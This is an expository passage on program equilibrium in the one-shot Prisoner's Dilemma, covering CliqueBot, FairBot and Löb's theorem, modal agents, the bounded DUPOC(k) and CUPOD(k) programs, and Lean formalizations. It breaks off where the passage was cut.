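An obvious way to make CliqueBot less fragile is to give it a list of other texts to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues warn that every program on the list must cooperate in return, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose Row and Column have different versions of CliqueBot, and Row adds Column's text to her program's list. Her program now cooperates with Column's, but Column's still defects because Row's text differs from its own. Row's program has become exploitable, and her payoff falls from 1 to 0.

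Both players can avoid this by making the change together. Howard describes a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither cooperates with its own copy. Quining also lets each program recognize the other without containing the other's full text, which would be impossible because each would have to be longer than the other. P and Q differ in a single character, so each program rebuilds its own text, swaps that character, and compares the result with its opponent's text. Both programs are unexploitable, and together they form an equilibrium.

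Howard offered this pair as a model of symbiosis, in which the individuals that cooperate aren't related. He also considered the objection that two identical programs are one individual and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. He answered that a program could compare only the subroutines the two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the programs could differ in everything else.

A partial comparison of this kind is safe only if the matching part determines the move. Otherwise, an opponent could include the matching subroutine without using it. Howard draws a parallel with the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others who have it. A mutant with the label but without the altruism can exploit the other carriers. CliqueBot can't be exploited this way because the label it checks is the opponent's whole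 program.

Nakayama generalises CliqueBot to programs that recognise a wider group of "kin", provided that an algorithm can always decide whether two programs are related. Each such program cooperates with its kin, but none can recognise all the other kin-recognising programs that use the same definition of kinship. A program also cannot cooperate with everything that behaves as it does, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A program can instead look for a proof of how its opponent will behave and defect if it finds none, which allows programs with different source code to cooperate.

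## A program that cooperates when it can prove cooperation

FairBot is a program of this kind. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it:

```
FairBot(opponent_source):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) = C": return C
    else: return D
```

Statements in Peano arithmetic, or PA, are only about whole numbers. Gödel numbering encodes programs and proofs as numbers, which turns statements about them into statements about numbers. For every statement φ, PA therefore has a formula, written □φ, that means "some number encodes a proof of φ".

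Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes this formula from the claim PA ⊢ φ, which also means that PA proves φ. PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA, made from outside it, whereas □φ belongs to PA's own language and can appear inside a proof. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA ⊢ X(FairBot) = C, and PA can prove this fact about FairBot from its definition:

PA ⊢ (FairBot(X) = C) ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C)

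FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself. The diagonal lemma, logic's counterpart to quining, guarantees that a formula that refers to itself in this way exists.

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) treats FairBot as a program that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. DUPOC(k), the version with a limit on proof length, needs no oracle.

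### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so X does cooperate. Therefore, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. The argument does not depend on how X works or how long the proof is, so it holds for every program an opponent could submit.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that soundness also implies that a search for a proof of a false statement must fail, because no such proof exists at any length. "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is false, so FairBot never finds a proof of it and defects.

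A program with a sound proof system can also avoid exploitation by proving something weaker. One such program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that "if CIMCIC cooperates with this opponent, the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC". Because anything it proves is true, the opponent must cooperate whenever CIMCIC does.

It would not be enough for the proof system to be consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore creates no contradiction, but the resulting system is unsound. A constructed opponent shows the danger:

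```
ContradictionBot(opponent_source):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "0 = 1": return C
    else: return D
```

PA does not prove 0 = 1, so ContradictionBot always defects. In the extended system, however, the false axiom implies that ContradictionBot cooperates. A FairBot that used this system would cooperate with ContradictionBot and get the sucker payoff of 0.

This exploit works only because ContradictionBot's search never ends. If an opponent halts, the record of its computation gives a proof in PA of the move it makes. A consistent extension of PA can't also prove that the opponent makes the other move, so consistency is enough to prevent the exploit by opponents that halt.

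### Two FairBots

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, soundness rules out (C, D) and (D, C), but both (C, C) and (D, D) fit FairBot's definition. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, both copies cooperate and the proof is correct. If PA doesn't prove it, both copies defect without making any proof incorrect.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result that LaVictoire and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft. Duclaux and colleagues note that one might expect defection, because the proof seems to require an infinite regress in which FairBot proves that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on. Critch describes the same puzzle for a FairBot with an enormous limit on proof length, such as 10^100 characters.

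The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

*For any statement φ, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.*

The formula □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who accepts that PA is sound accepts this formula for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves the formula only when it also proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is the statement that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1. As Levine notes, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

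Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's, applied to a slightly larger system. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.

1. Add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom. The new system is consistent, because a contradiction derived from the new axiom would amount to a proof of φ in PA.
2. The new system still proves □φ → φ. Since it also has the axiom that φ is false, it proves that □φ is false, meaning that PA does not prove φ.
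3. By the reasoning in step 1, which the new system can carry out too, it follows that the new system is consistent. The new system therefore proves its own consistency.
4. Gödel's theorem also applies to the new system, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. PA must therefore prove φ after all.

Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from FairBot's definition that if a proof of φ exists, FairBot cooperates with FairBot. This is the formula □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. Since FairBot cooperates when such a proof exists, it cooperates with its copy.

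### Two FairBots written differently

LaVictoire and colleagues call this argument the "simple version" of the proof, since it relies on both players happening to submit the same program. Their fuller version uses two separate programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and let B be the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. FairBot₁ searches for a proof of B, and FairBot₂ searches for a proof of A.

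1. **PA ⊢ (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B).** This comes from the definitions of the two programs. If PA proves B, FairBot₁ cooperates, and if PA proves A, FairBot₂ cooperates.
2. **PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).** This follows from line 1 by ordinary logic. If PA proves both A and B, each program has the proof it is looking for.
3. **PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).** Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extend it by one step to get a proof of A, or a proof of B.
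4. **PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).** This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. **PA ⊢ A ∧ B.** Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as φ.

PA therefore proves B, so FairBot₁ cooperates, and PA proves A, so FairBot₂ cooperates. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one specified in the language of recursion theory. Howard and McAfee wrote their CliqueBots in these two forms, and these would have defected against each other.

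The two FairBots need not use the same proof system. It is enough that both systems contain a common system, such as PA, for which Löb's theorem holds, and that the common system can prove that both systems contain it. A proof of "A and B" in the common system is then also a proof in each program's own system, and the five lines still hold.

LaVictoire and colleagues apply this to a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". It cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the true axiom "PA is consistent". The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA.

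Each player earns 2 in this match, but the pair of programs is not an equilibrium. The player whose FairBot uses PA+1 can switch to ContradictionBot and earn 3, because the other FairBot's proof system is unsound. Löb's theorem leads programs to cooperate even when their proof systems are unsound, but a program needs a sound system to be safe from exploitation.

If both FairBots use sound proof systems, neither can be exploited. Since they also cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium, even if their source code differs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the equilibrium for two identical FairBots in the same two parts, using Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate and a separate argument to show that neither player gains by deviating.

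### What Peano arithmetic cannot prove about FairBot

The argument that FairBot is safe comes from outside PA, and PA cannot reproduce it. The match against DefectBot is the simplest example. Let φ be the statement "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three statements about a failed search, which in this match, with no limit on proof length, become:

- PA does not prove φ. This is true, because φ is false and PA is sound.
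- PA proves that φ is false. This is also true, because DefectBot's code contains nothing but the instruction to defect.
- PA proves that PA does not prove φ. This is false.

PA can't prove the last of these because "PA does not prove φ" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including φ. Conversely, PA proves that φ is false, so a proof of φ would make PA inconsistent.

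FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates with it, but PA cannot prove that FairBot defects. PA+1 can, because it includes the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it uses PA+1 for that proof.

PA+1 has the same problem with a different opponent. FairBot cooperates with ContradictionBot only if PA proves "PA proves 0 = 1". Showing that no such proof exists requires PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Soundness guarantees that FairBot is safe against every opponent, but no system in the series PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on proves this, because the sequence of opponents and systems can be continued indefinitely.

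This limitation also explains why a mirror image of Löb's argument can't lead two FairBots to mutual defection. PA can prove that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects if there is a proof that its opponent defects, because FairBot defects only if there is no proof of cooperation, and PA can't rule out that it proves both cooperation and defection.

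### Modal agents

FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. Formally, each modal agent X has a logical formula F and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, and for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ F(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C)

In F, every reference to the opponent's moves must be inside a □. A modal agent can therefore respond to what PA proves about its opponent's moves, but not to the moves themselves. An agent that refers only to itself and its opponent has rank 0. If an agent refers to a third agent, that agent must have a lower rank, which prevents circular definitions.

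| Agent | Rank | Condition for cooperating with Z |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | Always true |
| DefectBot | 0 | Always false |
| ContradictionBot | 0 | □(0 = 1) |
| FairBot | 0 | □(Z(FairBot) = C) |
| JustBot | 1 | □(Z(FairBot) = C) |

The rule about □ also ensures that a match between any two modal agents has exactly one outcome. It excludes, for example, programs that match or reverse their opponent's move. Barasz, LaVictoire and their co-authors wrote a Haskell program that works out the result of a match from the two formulas, without searching for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues cite a Lean library by A. M. Berns with a machine-checked theory of modal agents. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes another library for nine programs with limited proof searches.

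A reader of the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* worked out, with help from the language model Claude, which rank-0 modal agents are unexploitable. If F contains no □ inside another □, there are only four, not counting equivalent formulas: DefectBot, ContradictionBot, FairBot, and a version of FairBot that cooperates only if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

The extra condition in this last program is true, but it makes the program defect against its own copy. For two copies to cooperate, PA would have to prove that they do. Any such proof would also show that PA is consistent, because the program cooperates only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the search fails and both copies defect. FairBot is the only one of the four that cooperates with itself.

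Nesting one □ inside another allows more programs, such as one that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable, by two applications of soundness, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. It is not equivalent to FairBot, because PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program. PrudentBot defects because even PA+1 can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot.

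CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. They show that a modal agent always treats equivalent opponents alike. A modal agent's formula depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's moves, and PA proves the same things about the moves of equivalent opponents. CliqueBot, however, cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against an equivalent copy with an added comment.

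### JustBot and the choice of program space

JustBot and FairBot have the same condition for cooperating in the table above, so they are behaviourally equivalent. But FairBot's proof is about the match it is playing, while JustBot's is about a match between its opponent and FairBot, so the opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, called TextBot here, can exploit JustBot.

JustBot cooperates with itself. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. JustBot cooperates with FairBot if such a proof exists. PA can prove that it exists, so PA also proves that JustBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot and JustBot both search for this last proof when they play against JustBot, so both cooperate with it.

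| | FairBot | JustBot | TextBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **JustBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **TextBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If players may submit any program, two JustBots are not an equilibrium, because a player can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to TextBot. TextBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with FairBot, which cooperates in return. FairBot and TextBot therefore form an equilibrium, as do two FairBots.

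*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* calls a game in which players may submit only modal agents the "modal combat version" of that game. This restriction excludes TextBot and every other program that could exploit JustBot, because they treat equivalent programs differently. Two JustBots are therefore an equilibrium of this version. They are also a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of players can change programs together and make at least one member better off without making another worse off. One player acting alone can't get more than 2, and any outcome that gives one player more than 2 gives the other 0.

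Two FairBots are an equilibrium under both sets of rules, because FairBot's proof is always about its opponent's move against FairBot itself.

A program's proofs can also fail to cover its actual opponent if it is not told exactly which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC(k) that receives only a probability for each program its opponent might be. It adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it if they were given its identity, and it cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold. This version is exploitable because, although each proof is correct, the actual opponent may be a program that none of them covers.

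## A program with a limited search for proof of cooperation

FairBot may have to search forever, so no computer can run it. DUPOC(k) looks for the same proof but stops once it has tried every string of up to k characters:

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent_source):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that "opponent(DUPOC(k)) = C": return C
    return D
```

The number k is part of the program's text, so DUPOC(10) and DUPOC(1000) are different programs. In the version by Critch and colleagues, the program goes through the strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and uses a proof checker to test whether each one is a valid proof. There are finitely many such strings, so DUPOC(k) always halts. It halts even against an opponent that runs forever, because it examines the opponent's code without running it. A limit of k lines would not guarantee halting,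 since a line can be arbitrarily long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, presented his 2016 result on such programs as a reply to critics who had objected to the unbounded theory's use of halting oracles and doubted that all of its results would carry over to finite computations. Critch's result resolves this doubt for FairBot but not for every modal agent. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper that bounded analogues of its results "have yet to be proved".

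### Safe at every bound

"Unexploitable" could mean several things for a program with limited computation. In cryptography, for instance, a system usually counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. The definition for DUPOC(k) is stricter:

*For every k and every opponent, the outcome of DUPOC(k) against that opponent is never (C, D).*

The opponent may have a much larger proof bound than DUPOC(k), or run for a billion times as long. Critch and colleagues prove that DUPOC(k) meets this definition using the same soundness argument that applies to FairBot. DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements.

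This argument doesn't depend on the size of k or the opponent's computing power. ReverseBot, a program invented for this example, has more computing power than DUPOC(k). It runs DUPOC(k)'s entire search to work out what DUPOC(k) will do, then makes the opposite move. If DUPOC(k) found a proof that ReverseBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and ReverseBot would defect, so the proof would be wrong. A sound system contains no such proof, so DUPOC(k) defects. ReverseBot therefore cooperates, and its player gets 0 while DUPOC(k)'s player gets 3.

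Critch gave unexploitability more prominence over time. The abstract of his 2016 preprint emphasises that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is robust because it doesn't depend on how the opponent is written, and it doesn't mention exploitation. The published version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019), describes agents that cooperate "while remaining unexploitable": they sometimes reach (C, C) and never receive (C, D) as player 1. In 2022, Critch and colleagues separated the two claims, proving unexploitability for every k and every opponent, but cooperation only for large k and particular opponents.

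### What the guarantee rests on

The argument needs a sound proof checker. Critch and colleagues assume one, and the checker is the only function in their paper for which they give no code. Duclaux and colleagues instead specify a proof system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the moves C and D, and prove it sound by showing that all its axioms are true of the whole numbers. This soundness proof doesn't protect a player whose checker has a bug. If the checker accepted an invalid proof that DefectBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) would cooperate with DefectBot and its player would get 0.

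DUPOC(k) also has to receive the code its opponent runs. If Column could show CooperateBot's text and then run DefectBot, DUPOC(k) would find a correct proof about a program that wasn't playing. The rules of the program game exclude this, since the computer runs the same text that it hands to the other player's program.

Human institutions have no such computer, but Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions could inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, and attach the records to a signed statement that both will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will, the statement leads both to cooperate and so becomes true. The safety of such institutions would depend on how thoroughly they inspect each other.

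DUPOC(k) defects when its search fails. A program with the opposite default would cooperate with any opponent whose defection it could not prove in time, so an opponent could exploit it by making its own defection hard to prove.

### Cooperation only above a threshold

The bound k does not affect safety, but it determines whether DUPOC(k) ever cooperates. The table lists DUPOC(k)'s move first and uses the version of ReverseBot written for the same k.

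| Opponent | k = 10 | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CliqueBot | D, D | D, D |
| ReverseBot | D, C | D, C |
| A copy of itself | D, D | C, C |

A proof has to contain the statement it proves. In the notation of Critch and colleagues, the statement "opp(DUPOC_k.source) == C" takes 24 characters, so DUPOC(10), which searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, can't prove that any opponent cooperates. It always defects, like DefectBot, and two copies of it earn 1 each.

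CooperateBot's cooperation follows directly from its code, so a moderately large k is enough. Critch and colleagues expect that a hardworking undergraduate could write, by hand, a fully rigorous proof of the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects. They expect the proof to take no more than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, in any reasonable proof language.

A player who chooses too small a k therefore loses the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P = 1, but doesn't risk the sucker payoff.

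The match between two copies is harder to predict. Critch and colleagues polled about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, giving each audience around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect, usually because the proof seemed to involve an infinite regress that could never fit into k characters. The polls were informal, and people in the same group could influence one another, but the answers suggest that even specialists find the result surprising.

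### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Two copies cooperate for large k because of a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch and colleagues state the theorem as follows:

*Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k₂.*

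Here f is an increasing, computable function that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself", and let f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The required implication follows from DUPOC(k)'s code. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds one and cooperates, so p(k) is true. By the theorem, the system proves p(k) for every k above k₂, and because the system is sound, the two copies cooperate.

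The logarithm appears because a proof about DUPOC(k) has to include the number k, which has about log₁₀ k digits. The number 10¹⁰⁰, for example, has 101 digits. Making k ten times as large lets the search check proofs ten times as long, but adds only one digit each time k appears in a proof. The length limit therefore grows much faster than the length a proof needs.

The proof also uses a limit on the cost of checking proofs. Critch and colleagues assume a constant e\* such that, given any proof of n characters, one can write a second proof of at most e\* × n characters which verifies that the first is valid. Critch's general version allows this cost to grow faster. The main steps, with f(k) = k, are:

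1. Set aside a fixed fraction of the bound, g(k) = k / (2(1 + e\*)). By the diagonal lemma there is a statement ψ(k) that means "if this statement has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. A second proof, at most e\* × g(k) characters long, then verifies that the first exists. Together they yield p(k), because ψ(k) promises p(k) on exactly this condition. The two proofs take up at most (1 + e\*) × g(k) = k/2 characters. The steps that connect them need only a multiple of log k, so for large k there is a proof of p(k) within k characters.
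3. By DUPOC(k)'s code, p(k) is true if it has a proof within k characters. Combined with step 2, this means that if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. But that is what ψ(k) means, so the system has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. Step 3 gives a single proof that covers all large k. Applying it to one particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so for large enough k the result fits within g(k). The condition in ψ(k) then holds, and p(k) follows.

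The proof avoids an infinite regress because ψ(k) refers to itself, so nothing has to contain a complete copy of the other program's reasoning.

Suppose, for illustration, that e\* is 9 and the proof in step 4 takes a million characters. Then g(k) = k/20, so k must be at least 20 million. Critch and colleagues leave calculating real proof lengths as an open problem, so the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

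They also concede that the proof may be unsatisfying, because ψ(k) is hard to relate to anything the two programs do. They conjecture that the ordinary Löb theorem has a more direct proof, one that refers to itself as a whole. It would start from "This proof is a proof of C", infer that C has a proof, and conclude by assumption that C is true. Such a proof would correspond closely to the signed statement they imagine for institutions.

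### Whether a real program can reach the threshold

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, doubted that the theorem applies to programs that can actually run. The axioms of Peano arithmetic fit the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. No set of axioms of this kind can exclude these models. Stevens argued that the threshold might be one of these non-standard numbers, in which case two FairBots would need an infinitely long search to find a proof that they cooperate.

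Stevens was responding to an early version of Critch's preprint, and the objection doesn't hold against the theorem as Critch and colleagues state it. They assert from outside the proof system that k₂ exists as an ordinary whole number. The steps above also show that it depends only on e\* and on the lengths of particular finite proofs. The threshold could still be far too large to be practical.

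### A version that randomises

Critch and colleagues also apply the theorem to programs that randomise. PDUPOC(k, q) searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q; otherwise it defects. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

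PDUPOC(k, q) sometimes gets the sucker payoff, so the definition based on moves doesn't suit it, but its player is protected on average. With the payoffs here, a player gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 if she defects herself. Two copies therefore earn 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q each, which is 1.9 when q = 0.9. If a player switches to a program that cooperates with probability less than q, she faces certain defection and earns at most 1. If she switches to one that provably cooperates with probability at least q, she earns at most 1 + q. So for large k, the two copies are an equilibrium.

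### What the system can prove about a limited search

PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A limit on proof length changes this. For any particular k and φ, the system can prove

□ₖφ → φ

which means "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ is true". There are two cases:

- If φ has such a proof, the system proves φ, and the formula follows.
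- If φ has no such proof, the system can go through every string of up to k characters and verify that none of them proves φ. It therefore proves that □ₖφ is false, and the formula follows again.

This follows from standard facts. Duclaux and colleagues state the one behind the second case: when a particular limited search fails, the system can prove that it fails. If φ is "Y cooperates with DUPOC(k)", the formula is the key step in showing that DUPOC(k) is safe against Y. The system can therefore prove, for each k and each opponent, what PA can't prove for FairBot in general.

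This is consistent with Löb's theorem, by which PA proves the formula without a limit, □φ → φ, only if it proves φ. Checking every string deals with one value of k at a time, and the resulting proof gets longer as k grows. The bounded Löb theorem requires a single proof that covers every large k. For the statement that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, such a proof follows from the program's code. No such proof exists for 0 = 1, because it would show that 0 = 1 has no proof of any length, and the system would have proved its own consistency.

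The exhaustive proof is also usually far too long for DUPOC(k) to find. ReverseBot cooperates only because DUPOC(k)'s search fails. If the system could prove that failure in much less than k characters, a few more lines would prove that ReverseBot cooperates, and DUPOC(k) would find this proof and cooperate. That would contradict the search's failure, so any proof that the search fails must be nearly k characters long or longer. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point with a program that defects only if it can't find a proof that it defects.

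The minimum length of such proofs is, in general, an open question. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof that a contradiction can't be proved in n or fewer symbols must itself have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols is always enough.

### Cooperation that is easy to check

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can verify within its bound that its opponent cooperates with it. Whether it can verify this can depend heavily on how the opponent is written. One example is CupodTrollBot, a program that Duclaux and colleagues study. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to that of one particular program, which is not DUPOC(k). It defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise.

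This search always fails against DUPOC(k), so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC(k) can confirm this only by proving, within k characters, that another search with the same bound fails. Whether it can depends on the open question about proof length. If it can, both players earn 2; otherwise, DUPOC(k)'s player earns 3 and CupodTrollBot's earns 0. The outcomes of two of DUPOC(k)'s matches among the eight programs depend on the same question.

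CupodTrollBot's player could avoid the problem by having the program compare the two texts character by character. The program would make the same moves, but DUPOC(k) could verify them for large k, because proving that two texts are different requires only one position where their characters differ.

Critch's 2016 paper gives a general condition under which two different programs cooperate. It uses an increasing function G, which sets how much additional proof length a program allows for an opponent with a long source code. An agent Aₖ is G-fair if the system proves that, for every opponent Y,

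*if "Y cooperates with Aₖ" has a proof of at most k + G(length of Y) characters, then Aₖ cooperates with Y.*

The robust cooperation theorem then states that for any two G-fair agents Aₖ and Bₖ there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. The two agents can have different code and different bounds. The theorem has two conditions:

- For large k, verifying a proof whose length is proportional to log k must take fewer than k characters.
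- G(ℓ) must grow faster than the number of characters needed to verify a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ.

If verification takes at most e\* times the length of the original proof, the condition on log k always holds, and G(ℓ) = ℓ² grows fast enough. The allowance for length matters because a proof about an opponent with a longer text may need to be longer. FairBotₖ in the 2016 paper includes this allowance, but DUPOC(k) stops at k characters against every opponent.

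G-fairness and unexploitability are separate properties. An unexploitable program cooperates *only if* its opponent cooperates, while a G-fair program cooperates *if* its opponent's cooperation has a short enough proof. Applied to the programs described so far, the definitions give:

| | G-fair | Unexploitable |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No |
| DefectBot | No | Yes |
| CliqueBot | No | Yes |
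| FairBotₖ (2016) | Yes | Yes |

CooperateBot is G-fair because it cooperates with everyone, but CliqueBot is not, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove. Any two programs that are both G-fair and unexploitable cooperate with each other once their bounds are large enough, and they form an equilibrium because no opponent can exploit either of them.

Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC(k) gives other players a reason to write clear programs. A cooperative program written in "spaghetti code" too tangled to analyse earns 0 against DUPOC(k), while a legible one earns 2. Since DUPOC(k) also cooperates with G-fair opponents, it rewards programs that reward legible cooperation. Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population containing DUPOCs would evolve to contain only G-fair programs.

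Duclaux and colleagues simulated a related process in which programs that earn more become more common. They used their eight programs and payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC(k) survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These results assume one answer to the question about proof length. With the other answer, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with three related sets of programs. Every population reached full cooperation with two of the sets, and 97.5% did with the third, which has ten programs. The payoffs in these simulations ignore the time that programs spend searching.

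### The cost of the search

Trying every string takes time that grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues' code uses Python's set of 100 printable characters, so each additional character allowed in a proof multiplies the number of strings by 100. With k = 10 there are about 10²⁰ strings. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years, and it would find no proof. Fortnow's rule lowers a player's payoff for every step her program takes, so a search this long could take away nearly everything she earned.

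Critch and colleagues acknowledge that this search is "terribly inefficient", and that Oesterheld thought it might take too much computation to be practical. They reply that the programs can search in any order, because the proof of the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on it. If both programs began with the proof that two copies cooperate, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Real theorem provers also use heuristics to try promising proofs first. But a search that is fast for one kind of opponent may be slow for others, so players have to trade speed against the variety of programs they can cooperate with.

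This reply applies only to matches in which a proof exists. Against DefectBot, the search order makes no difference, because DUPOC(k) has to try every string before it defects. A modified version could simultaneously search for a proof that its opponent defects, and stop as soon as it found one. This would not change any of its moves, since a sound system can't prove both that an opponent defects and that it cooperates. The full search would then be necessary only against opponents for which neither proof is short, such as ReverseBot.

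### Attempts to implement DUPOC

In 2022 Critch and colleagues posed implementing DUPOC(k) as an open problem. They asked whether two copies with a heuristic search, written in a proof assistant such as HOL or Coq, could run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation, and conjectured that they could. A user who wanted to try this posted the question *How can we formalize a game where each player is a program* on a site about proof assistants, asking how to define such a program in Coq. The sketch in the post limits the number of search steps instead of the proof length.

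Later work has concentrated on proving what the programs do. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers all 45 pairings of its nine programs in the proof assistant Lean, including each program against itself. People first proved the outcomes, and then an automated system built on language models found its own proofs for 40 of them.

Duclaux and colleagues produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in roughly two months. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof. Their library labels each result as holding for every k or only for all sufficiently large k. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, but its cooperation with a copy of itself holds only for sufficiently large k.

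Duclaux and colleagues did not run the searches, which they consider finite in principle but computationally impractical. They confirm that two copies cooperate for large k, but they don't provide the running program that Critch and colleagues asked for.

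## A program with a limited search for proof of defection

DUPOC(k) defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also describe its mirror image, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects:

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent_source):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that "opponent(CUPOD(k)) = D": return D
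    return C
```

If the proof system is sound, CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, for any k. It defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects, so the outcome (D, C) is impossible and the opponent never gets the sucker payoff. For DUPOC(k), the same reasoning shows instead that the player who submits the program never gets that payoff.

CUPOD(k)'s own player has no such protection, as two examples from Critch and colleagues illustrate:

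- **CUPOD(10) against DefectBot gives (C, D).** DefectBot does defect, but no proof of this fits into 10 characters. The search fails, CUPOD(10) cooperates, and its player gets 0.
- **CUPOD(10⁹) against DefectBot gives (D, D).** A billion characters should be enough for a proof that DefectBot defects. CUPOD(10⁹) finds the proof and defects, and both players get 1.

CUPOD(10) in fact cooperates with every opponent, as CooperateBot does, because its bound is too short for any proof it could use.

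### An exploiter for every bound

The second example might suggest that a large enough k makes CUPOD(k) safe. It does stop DefectBot, but there is a program that exploits CUPOD(k) at every bound, using the same search:

```
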